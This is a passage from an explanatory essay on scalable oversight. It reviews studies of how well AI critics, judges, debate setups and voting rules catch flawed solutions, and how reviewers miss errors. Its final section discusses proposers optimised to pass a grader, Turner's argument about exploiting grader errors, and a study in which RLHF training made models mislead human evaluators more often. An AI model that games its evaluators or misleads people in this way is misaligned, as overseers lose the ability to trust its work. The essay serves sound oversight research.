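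*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment to vary the ability of both critic and proposer. Each of 15 models, from very small ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved problems as a proposer and checked all the models' solutions as a critic. The test set contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. The critics received the problem and the solution but not the right answer.

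As the proposers improved, their correct solutions became slightly easier to recognise and their wrong ones much harder to catch. For example, the critic Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak proposer, but only 17 per cent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every proposer had got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't just because strong proposers fail on harder problems.

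In the notation used earlier, *F* rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If the critic accepts the same share of correct solutions from both proposers, and the weaker one is right half the time, the stronger one must be right 72 per cent of the time for its accepted solutions to be as reliable. A stronger proposer may well be that accurate. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter two related proposers' solutions to fairly easy mathematics problems, the larger proposer's accepted solutions were still more often correct than the smaller one's, but its lead shrank from 10.3 percentage points before filtering to 2.5 after. The employer still gets better work from the better proposer, but the critic improves that work less.

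Strong proposers' mistakes get past critics, apparently because they are less obvious. Zhou and colleagues had another model search nearly 100,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers, and found fewer of these flaws in stronger proposers' work. A strong proposer might overlook a case near the start and then reason correctly from there, so a critic looking for inconsistencies would find none.

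Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, found the same pattern with stronger models. They gave 80 recent mathematics olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and human experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. When the same three models acted as critics, they all caught mistakes most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest proposer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching its own mistakes, and GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's.

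This seems to conflict with the code game, where critics caught working attempts equally often regardless of which model made them. One possible reason is that the proposers altered an existing program, so most of the code the critic saw was of the same quality regardless of the proposer. In the mathematics experiments, the proposer wrote the whole solution, and a stronger proposer left fewer signs of carelessness around the real mistake. If this explains the difference, stronger proposers are harder to critique mainly because the work around the flaw is better, which can happen even if the proposer isn't trying to deceive anyone.

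### How much it helps to be good at the task

Critics that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions, but in Zhou and colleagues' experiment the size of the advantage depended on how hard the problem was. On problems of medium difficulty, a critic's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Qwen3-32B could solve about 60 per cent of one group of these problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 per cent, but they checked solutions almost equally well. On very easy problems, models that solved nearly everything could still differ by about 10 percentage points in checking accuracy, so solving ability no longer predicted which model checked better.

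The results on hard problems arise partly because critics often work out their own answer and compare it with the proposer's. If the critic's answer is wrong, it rejects correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39 per cent of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems. A critic that works this way can even do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the critic always chooses a wrong one. It will reject every correct solution. If the proposer's wrong solutions pick between the two wrong options at random, the critic will accept half of them. Its average accuracy across correct and wrong solutions, with each kind weighted equally, is 25 per cent.

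Paying more for a stronger critic may bring little benefit. Replacing a small critic, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o made little difference to the quality of accepted solutions when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the proposer was strong. Zhou and colleagues found similar overall patterns in two models that reason at length before answering, although these were better at catching errors on easier problems. A critic much stronger than any they tested might still help on hard problems, since their best critic failed to solve many of them.

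Hard2Verify covers a wider range of critics, 29 in all, and the weak ones failed by approving almost everything. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps and caught only about 14 per cent of the wrong ones. GPT-5 did best, and its accuracies on correct and wrong steps averaged 87 per cent.

Pandit and colleagues also found that when the three proposers graded their own solutions, the share of steps they graded correctly was nearly always higher than the share they had written correctly. This is a low bar for showing that checking is easier than doing, because a critic that approves every step grades exactly as many steps correctly as the proposer wrote correctly. To do better, a critic only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

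The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, which appeared in July 2026. They had 11 models write proofs for university-level problems and also judge 888 proofs that experts had already marked. Some of the results are:

| Model | Score for its own undergraduate proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
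|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 83% | 67% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95% | 39% | 32% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best model at writing proofs and gpt-oss-120b could write very few, but Opus rejected no more flawed proofs than gpt-oss-120b did. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to write proofs doesn't correspond closely to its ability to reject flawed ones.

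The critics probably differ less than the column of rejected proofs suggests. Claude Opus 4.8 also accepted nearly all the valid proofs, while GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of them. Signal detection theory separates how well a critic can tell two things apart from how readily it objects. On the theory's standard assumptions, the ability to distinguish valid from flawed proofs is about 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.4 for both GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, where 0 is guessing. Much of the difference between these critics may therefore be strictness, which different instructions might change. On Hard2Verify, the same calculation gives 2.4 for GPT-5 and about 1.0 for GPT-4.1, so there the weaker critic was worse at telling valid work from flawed work.

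When two critics are equally discerning, the better one depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If half of the proofs are valid, Claude Opus 4.8 is better than GPT-5.5 when a false acceptance is less than about half as harmful as a false rejection, and GPT-5.5 is better otherwise. All of the critics probably scored lower on this benchmark than they would on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which an earlier critic had given inconsistent verdicts.

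Critics with similar overall scores can also miss different flaws. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an AI system's work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16 per cent on research tasks and 21 per cent on coding tasks. A single rating can't show this difference, which matters because a second critic is useful mainly for catching flaws that the first one misses.

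### When the critic has to convince a judge

In most of these tests the critic only had to say whether a solution was right. Christiano's team B also has to explain the flaw to the employer, which is harder. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured both skills on long solutions from medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. The critic first had to say whether a solution was flawed and, if it was, identify the same error as a human expert. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at noticing that a solution was flawed but worse at identifying the flaw.

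Critics had particular trouble with bad arguments for true conclusions. In one programming test, they had to explain the flaws in arguments about whether a program worked. The best model's explanation matched the experts' 77 per cent of the time in the main version, but only 40 per cent of the time when the argument had reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Individual human experts did worse in both versions, at 60 and 26 per cent, so some of these errors may be hard to identify.

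*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separated the critic from the judge, as Christiano had. A strong model proposed a solution and another copy of the same model criticised it, so there was no capability gap between proposer and critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge heard the proposer defend its solution without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples.

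Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, rose by 14 to 16 points, although one of the gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from the judge recognising more wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

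Criticism helped when the strong model, as critic, was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where criticism didn't help, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The strong model's lead in solving problems was not the deciding factor. It solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than the judge in the programming pair where criticism helped, and 8.7 and 13.2 points more in the two pairs where it didn't. Nor was it enough for the strong model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since this was true in every pair.

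The judge also has to check what the critic says. In the successful pairs, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In one failed pair, the judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of the cases examined when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when there was one. With a critic, it summarised the disagreement instead of resolving it. The critic's lack of an advantage and the judge's failure to check always occurred together, so Elasky and colleagues can't say which matters more. They regard the rule as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

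If the rule holds up, a critic that is no stronger than the proposer can still be useful, provided it is stronger than the judge. This is encouraging for Christiano's employer, who is much weaker than both teams. But a weak judge may also be unable to check the criticism, and then the critic's greater strength doesn't help.

More recent work has varied the judge while keeping the debaters the same. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate statements about little-known technologies. They designed the experiment so that about half of the judges would start with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 per cent to 58 per cent, a clear improvement, though 58 per cent isn't far above guessing. Reading the case of a single advocate,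 who might be on either side, didn't help.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges began much better informed than the people did, so a debate could help them less and a persuasive advocate of the wrong answer could do them more harm.

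The best way to present criticism may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative procedure in which two advisers try to settle their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The stronger judges could probably learn from opposing arguments that the weakest one couldn't follow. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. A cooperative procedure would also be a poor choice if both advisers wanted the judge to accept the same bad idea.

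### What tests with known answers leave out

A critic's detection rate depends on whose mistakes it is looking for. In *FindTheFlaws*, the medical errors were genuine mistakes GPT-4 had made on questions chosen to be difficult for it. For the mathematics problems, GPT-4 inserted errors into correct solutions (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, in a longer version of the paper). For the science questions, experts often rewrote the flawed solutions to make them more convincing to non-experts. These methods produce different flaws, which may not resemble those in a given proposer's work.

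For this reason, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a critic's miss rate must be measured on the proposer's own errors. A critic can be excellent at catching random mistakes and still miss the ones its proposer tends to make. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, caught only a quarter as many of Qwen3-32B's errors as its results on Llama-3.1-8B's work would have led one to expect. The proposer's errors may also change once it is rewarded for getting past the critic, and none of the tests in this section gave the proposer a chance to learn how to do that.

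The tests are also too small to measure very low miss rates. To be 95 per cent confident that a critic misses fewer than one flaw in 1,000, an employer would have to see it catch about 3,000 independent flaws in a row. Hard2Verify has only 780 wrong steps, and many aren't independent because they follow from an earlier mistake in the same solution. Results like these can show that a critic isn't good enough, but they can't confirm a lead of 1,200 points.

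These experiments also need someone who knows the answers. Recchia and colleagues asked two clinicians to answer each of 319 medical questions, and the clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 of the questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The researchers sensibly left these out of their results, because nobody could say whether the clinicians or the official answers were wrong. But the test therefore excludes the questions on which experts disagree, and Christiano's employer is likely to face many of those.

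If the experts who prepared a test have missed a flaw, a critic that finds it will lose marks for a false alarm. When Elasky and colleagues examined debates about a set of programming problems, they similarly found that some of the tests meant to decide whether a program was correct didn't match the description of what it should do.

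## Experiments that vary the time and number of checks

How long a critic should work depends heavily on whether some flaws are much harder to find than others, as the stopping rule showed. The value of having a critic check the same idea again also depends heavily on this. If all flaws are equally easy to find, the second check should catch the same share of the remaining flaws as the first. If some are much harder, it should catch a smaller share, because the first check will have found most of the easy ones.

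Researchers have rarely varied the time or number of checks in experiments with people. But several trials have measured how much one ordinary review catches, and researchers working with AI models have repeated the same check many times.

### Errors planted in medical papers

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper accepted by a medical journal, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody commented on more than five, according to a summary of the trial in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*. The trial randomly varied whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. Neither significantly affected how many weaknesses they found.

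A larger trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, tested whether training helps (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). The researchers recruited about 600 reviewers and prepared three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received a training package to study at home and the rest got no training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

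The training helped a little. In the second paper, the untrained reviewers found 2.13 major errors, those who studied at home found 3.14 and those who attended the course found 2.96. On the third paper, about six months later, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The trained reviewers didn't spend significantly longer on the papers, so they probably found the extra error in the second paper because they knew what to look for.

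These counts may understate how well the reviewers did. A reviewer needs only one or two major errors to recommend rejection, and Schroter and colleagues note that some may have stopped looking once they had enough. Even without training, 76 per cent of reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper. But a single serious flaw is much easier to miss. If a reviewer finds each major error independently with a probability of 0.29, the rate for the first paper, then the reviewer has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error in a paper with nine, but only a 29 per cent chance of finding the flaw in an idea that has just one.

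Seven or eight such reviewers would be enough to match the 92 per cent detection rate in the main example of the stopping rule, if they worked independently and every error were equally easy to find. But some errors were easier to find than others. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed that the randomisation was biased, about twice the average for all major errors, and Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study. Suppose that 60 per cent of reviewers find each of the easiest third of the errors and 13 per cent find each of the others. The average detection rate would be the same, but it would take about 15 reviewers to reach 92 per cent.

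### Hours, reading speed and team size

None of these trials told some reviewers to spend longer than others, so the evidence on time is mostly correlational. Nick Black and colleagues (1998) found that the quality of reviews for the *BMJ* rose with the time a reviewer had spent, up to three hours but not beyond. They scored the quality of the report and did not count the errors found. Conscientious reviewers may also both take longer and write better reports. At another medical journal, reviewers who spent more time wrote better reviews, but the link was no longer significant once researchers controlled for other reviewer characteristics.

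Software engineers have better data, because they can count the defects that a review missed and testing later found. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Developers who read no more than 200 lines an hour found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. Reading speed still mattered after the study controlled for the developers' ability. The study didn't assign reading speeds at random, though, and finding many defects may itself slow a review down.

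If all defects were equally easy to find and reviewing 200 lines an hour caught half of them, reviewing 400 lines an hour would catch 29 per cent and 100 lines an hour 75 per cent. But reviewers may get tired. In a blog post about another study of code review, Conley says reviewers find defects at a steady rate for about an hour, then more slowly. If this second-hand summary is right, a reviewer should take a break or hand over to a colleague after about an hour.

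Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, randomised the number of reviewers in 88 inspections over 18 months. They worked with professional developers who were writing a compiler at Lucent Technologies. For each inspection, they randomly chose whether to use one team or two, and whether each team had one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, they also varied whether the code's author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team started. None of these choices made a significant difference to how many defects the reviewers found, but some combinations took much longer.

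The study doesn't rule out a benefit from extra reviewers. Porter and colleagues couldn't know how many defects each piece of code contained, so they compared the number found per thousand lines, which depends on the code as well as the reviewers. With 88 inspections spread over several arrangements, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They also mention that reviewers often found completely different defects, which suggests that a second reviewer can catch defects the first misses. The delay is easier to explain, because each additional reviewer has a full calendar to schedule around. In the stopping rule's terms, extra reviewers raised *c* (the daily cost of checking) or the number of days, without clearly raising λ (the rate of finding flaws).

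### More candidates don't make the accepted one safer

With AI models, a common way to spend more computation is to have the proposer produce many candidate answers and submit one that the critic accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out how often the submitted answer is right. With *p* for the share of sound candidates and *T* and *F* for the critic's acceptance rates, as before, the critic accepts any given candidate with probability *s* = *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*. If there are *N* independent candidates and the system submits a random one of those accepted, then

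P(the system submits a sound answer) = (*pT*/*s*) · (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the probability, from Bayes' rule, that an accepted idea is sound. Iyengar calls it the precision ceiling, and it doesn't depend on *N*. The second factor is the chance that the critic accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as *N* grows.

In the employer's original example, where 30 per cent of ideas were sound, the chance that the submitted idea is sound has a ceiling of about 89 per cent. With ten candidates, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is sound and an 86 per cent chance that the submitted one is. With 20 candidates, those chances rise to 99.9 and 88.5 per cent. Adding more candidates after that barely helps, and further improvement requires a better critic or a better proposer.

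Iyengar found a much larger gap on 128 competition problems from the MATH collection. With enough attempts, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 98 per cent of them correctly at least once. But its most common answer was right for only about 43 per cent of the problems, however many attempts it made.

Repeated attempts by a proposer also solve fewer problems than you would expect from its average success rate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem 27 per cent of the time. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96 per cent of them at least once. The actual figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. An estimate of how many errors repeated checks will catch will likewise be too high if it relies only on the critic's average detection rate.

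### When a majority vote lets more flaws through

Following the majority of several critics can be more accurate than relying on one if their mistakes are independent and each is right more often than not. But if most critics find the same wrong answer convincing, a majority vote is more likely than a single critic to accept it.

According to Iyengar, going from one check to a majority vote of several lowers the ceiling if and only if it multiplies the acceptance of flawed answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of sound answers. A rise in the acceptance of flawed answers isn't enough to lower the ceiling, because the acceptance of sound answers may rise by a larger factor.

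For example, take 1,000 sound and 1,000 flawed answers. Each check accepts any sound answer 95 per cent of the time. Of the flawed answers, 600 are convincing, and each check accepts them 80 per cent of the time, while the other 400 are obviously wrong and get through only 10 per cent of the time. These are the results of different rules:

| Rule | Sound answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are sound |
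|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 950 | 520 | 64.6% |
| Majority of three checks | 993 | 549 | 64.4% |
| Majority of nine checks | 1,000 | 589 | 62.9% |
| All three checks must accept | 857 | 308 | 73.6% |
| All nine checks must accept | 630 | 81 | 88.7% |

With a majority vote of nine checks, true acceptances rise by about 5 per cent and false acceptances by 13 per cent. The vote rejects nearly all the obviously wrong answers, but it also accepts most of the convincing wrong answers that a single check would have rejected by chance. If every check must accept, one chance rejection is enough to remove a wrong answer, but with nine checks this rule also rejects over a third of the sound answers. If the critic accepted the convincing wrong answers every time, they would be in its blind spot and no voting rule could remove them.

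Real AI critics can be close to this example. Iyengar used published verdicts by eight AI models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight models. On average, a model accepted about 51 per cent of the wrong answers, so if the models had erred independently and every wrong answer had been equally convincing, at most about 15 per cent would have fooled six or more.

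Replacing one randomly chosen critic with a majority vote of nine chosen the same way raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent. In relative terms, acceptance rose by 5.2 per cent for wrong answers and 2.6 per cent for right ones, so the pooled figures meet the condition. When Iyengar looked at each problem separately, nine checks lowered the ceiling on 61 per cent of them, but the average ceiling hardly moved. The share of problems with a correct final answer changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. The extra checks therefore mostly wasted computation and did little harm.

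More checks did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With nine checks, the critic accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. The average ceiling rose from 0.57 to 0.64. With 64 candidates per question, the share of correct final answers rose by 4.8 percentage points.

Even on GPQA, a forecast based only on the critics' average error rates put the gain at 10 points, about twice the real one. The averages don't reflect how critics' error rates vary with the difficulty of the question. When Iyengar instead used the critics' record on each answer in a small sample of questions, the forecast was 4.6 points.

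The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an old model, so the error rates are out of date. Newer critics may also overlap less, as the earlier comparison of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 suggests.

### Repeating a check and refining it

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to make one critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, more accurate. The critic compared successful and failed attempts at the same task on Terminal-Bench, where an AI system completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gave the successful attempt the higher score.

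Averaging the scores from 16 repeats raised accuracy from 74.7 to 77.4 per cent, removing only about a tenth of the errors. If the repeats had been independent votes, each 74.7 per cent accurate, a majority vote of just 15 would have been right 98 per cent of the time. The critic presumably made most of the remaining errors for reasons that don't change from one run to the next.

The second method was a finer score. Normally a critic reports only the most likely score, so two quite different attempts often get the same one. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Going from the coarsest version to 20 levels raised accuracy from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent. This needs no additional reading of the attempts, since the critic already produces these probabilities.

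Finally, they had the critic judge the attempts by three different criteria. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy between 75.2 and 76.4 per cent, and all three together gave 78.3 per cent, slightly better than 16 repeats of one check. This suggests that adding a different check can improve accuracy more than repeating the same one. But these results all come from a sample of 200 attempts and one critic, and differences of about a point could be due to chance.

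Another refinement is to check each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) compare the two on mathematics problems. With a large budget, 63.1 per cent of answers to hard problems were correct with step-by-step checking, against 55.4 per cent with final-answer checking. On easy problems, the figures were 87.4 and 89.7 per cent. This evidence is weak because they write that step-by-step checking also won on the easy problems, which contradicts their results. The two methods also searched for solutions differently, so the checking may not explain the whole difference.

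### Dividing a budget between solving and checking

Generating candidates and checking them both use compute, so anyone using a proposer and a critic has to decide how much to give each. Singhi and colleagues (2025) fitted a rule for dividing the compute when the critic writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Iyengar reports that, under this rule, the best number of candidates grows in proportion to the compute budget raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per candidate to the budget raised to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, it would be best to generate about 3.7 times as many candidates and check each about 2.5 times as often.

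Iyengar tried an adaptation of this rule on other data, with each check costing as much as a candidate. It came within 0.05 percentage points of the best possible division on MATH-500, but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA. The simpler rules did worse on GPQA. Checking each candidate once fell 2.6 points short, and checking each nine times fell 3.8 points short. Additional checks help on these questions, but nine per candidate leave too little money for candidates.

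Iyengar instead proposes trying several checks on a small sample of problems with known answers, estimating how much the critics' errors overlap, and choosing the division from that estimate. On both sets, the chosen division scored within about 0.1 points of the best one. Assuming independent errors led to worse choices, losing 0.5 points on GPQA. These differences are small, but the procedure takes little compute, and no fixed rule did well everywhere.

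When a proposer has only one attempt, it can be best not to check it at all. An AI agent solved 32.5 per cent of real software problems when it submitted its only attempt unchecked. It solved 25.1 per cent when an AI critic had to accept the attempt first, because the critic rejected nearly a quarter of the correct repairs and the agent could not try again. A lenient critic worked best when the agent had two attempts, and a stricter one worked best when it had four or more.

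This result depends on the test's scoring, which treats submitting nothing as no better than submitting a faulty repair. Rejecting a flawed attempt therefore gains nothing unless another attempt can replace it. Christiano's employer would much rather have no autonomous AI than a treacherous one, so for that employer a critic can be worth using on a single idea, even if it rejects a quarter of sound ideas.

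### Longer reasoning can overturn a right answer

In the stopping model, a critic that works longer can waste money but never becomes less accurate, because it doesn't forget a flaw it has found. Longer reasoning may, however, make AI models less accurate. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) varied how long two models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, reasoned about competition problems. They added the word "Wait" to a model's reasoning if it tried to finish early, and made it answer when it reached the limit.

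Accuracy rose quickly at first, then slowly, and dipped slightly at the longest limits. Beyond a certain point, the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This point came earlier on easy problems than on hard ones. The same pattern appeared on science questions. In most of the reversals that Zhou, Ling and colleagues read, the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it.

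The figures don't fit together well. For example, one model's best accuracy on 60 problems is reported as 55.8 per cent, which is impossible with one answer per problem. The reported fall in accuracy is still plausible, and earlier research also found that accuracy can fall when reasoning gets too long. But a model forced to continue past the point where it would have stopped might be doing something it would never do otherwise. Zhou, Ling and colleagues respond that accuracy declined similarly when models reasoned at length without being forced to. Models also reason longer about harder problems, however, so that comparison is weak evidence that length itself lowers accuracy.

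These experiments tested models on solving problems, not on finding flaws in others' work, but a critic could reason its way out of a valid objection in the same way. Suppose a critic finds an existing flaw at a rate of 0.1 per day, as in the main example, but then dismisses it at a rate of 0.02 per day and may later find it again. The chance that the critic is objecting when it stops never exceeds 0.1/0.12, or about 83 per cent, however long it works. A judge can avoid this loss by asking the critic to report every objection as soon as it finds it, and having someone else examine any it later withdraws. This takes extra work because some of the withdrawn objections will have been wrong.

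### Choosing between more time, a repeat and a different critic

A critic clearly needs more time if it hasn't yet worked through the whole idea, like a developer who skims code at 400 lines an hour. Once it has, repeating the check is worthwhile if the critic catches a flaw on one reading and misses it on the next, but not if it misses the same flaws every time.

Some randomised evidence suggests that a different kind of human critic helps. In the trial reported in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, researchers added a methodological expert to the reviewers of some papers. Assessors who didn't know which papers had the expert rated the final versions of those papers higher. Suggesting a checklist to the existing reviewers had no significant effect. The expert was also an extra reviewer, so the benefit may not have come entirely from expertise. A Cochrane review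 of ten studies also found little benefit from trying to improve existing reviewers. Training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors, while emails reminding them to use a checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely authors report their work.

A less experienced critic can be the better choice if it has the right tool. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained early-career researchers with an online checklist tool spotted inadequate reporting in clinical trials more accurately than journals' usual review process. A reviewer who knows to look can easily check whether a paper reports how patients were assigned to groups, but a tool like this will probably help less with flaws that require judgement.

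The evidence on AI critics is thinner. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on a problem in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute its results. The pair caught three of its own false claims, and Koren thinks a single confident pass would have let one of them through. But Koren tested only one problem and didn't try a second copy of Claude as the critic, which might have caught the same mistakes.

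A critic that does well on one benchmark may not help on another. Iyengar tested a scoring system that combines many weaker critics. When it chose the highest-scoring candidate, it was right on 86 to 93 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81 per cent for the separate AI critics. On GPQA it was right on only 43 per cent, worse than a single call to one of those critics.

An employer can measure the value of a second check by trying it on flawed ideas that the first one passed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 ideas are flawed, and the critic has the error rates in the voting example. Its first check catches 48 per cent of the flawed ideas and misses the other 104. If it checks those again, it catches about 26, or 25 per cent. A different critic that also catches 48 per cent of flawed ideas, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would catch about 50 of the 104. If accepting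 a flawed idea costs $1 million, the repeat is worth about $26,000 per idea submitted and the different critic about $50,000, before subtracting the cost of the checks and of the sound ideas they reject. The employer should be willing to pay up to about $24,000 more per idea for the different critic, but only after confirming that it catches what the first one missed.

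## Experiments in which proposals are optimised to pass

In the tests so far, nobody chose ideas for their ability to get past a critic, as Christiano's team A would. A proposer that searches for high-scoring ideas will also find ones that the judge overrates, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose a judge scores ideas accurately, except that one idea in 10,000 is worthless but scores higher than any sound idea. A test on 100 ordinary ideas has a 99 per cent chance of revealing no mistakes. But if a proposer generates 50,000 ideas and submits the highest-scoring one, there is a 99 per cent chance that it is worthless. The judge's error rate on ordinary ideas is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform against this proposer.

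AI developers can optimise proposals in two main ways. They can have a model write many candidates and keep the one the judge scores highest, or they can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that highly scored behaviour becomes more likely. Training can go further than selection, because a model that has learned to fool the judge on one problem may also fool it on others.

### Turner's argument against optimising for a score

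In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against designing an AI system whose goal is to find plans that a grader scores highly. He imagined a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the two versions of the child behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and she unknowingly rates plans a little higher if they keep the child near that teacher. The child who cares about her ratings starts spending time near the teacher instead of working. As he gets cleverer he finds larger errors in her judgement, and eventually his best-rated plans have nothing to do with school. The child who cares about hard work has no reason to look for these errors.

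Turner's argument relies on the optimiser's curse. Anyone who picks the highest-rated of many options tends to pick one they have overrated, and the problem grows with the number of options. It does little harm to someone choosing among three research projects, but Turner thought it would ruin a very capable planner that searches an enormous number of plans. He was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand a proposer of the level he had in mind, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter than the proposer. If he is right, making team B smarter won't be enough. But these numbers are personal guesses that he didn't derive from a model or an experiment.

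He objects specifically to an AI that *wants* a high score. Using scores as rewards during training might produce such an AI, or one that cares about the work itself.

Other alignment researchers raised several objections. One is that a grader can have errors as long as the proposer can't find them. This seems right, and it means the problem depends on the capability gap between the two. Another is that the alternative has the same weakness. For example, a mother who tries to instil a love of hard work might get a child who takes harder and harder courses and fails them. Turner replied that a child with imperfect values may make such mistakes by accident, but isn't looking for them.

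A third objection is that charitable funders already grade proposals from people who want their money. The funders try to make their evaluations harder to fool, and nobody thinks the arrangement is doomed. Turner agreed that this makes sense in a world that already contains such applicants, but saw no reason to build more such applicants. Christiano's employer has already hired team A, so he is in the funders' position.

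Another option may be to limit the search. A system could generate plans like those a sensible person would write and favour the ones with higher scores, without searching for the highest possible score. This makes exploitation less likely, but the system will miss some of the best plans.

### Human evaluators with a few minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model better at fooling people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. Having people rate every answer would be too expensive, so developers use an automatic substitute for their ratings.

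Wen and colleagues had one model answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another write programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The students could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Rise in approval after training (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
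|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

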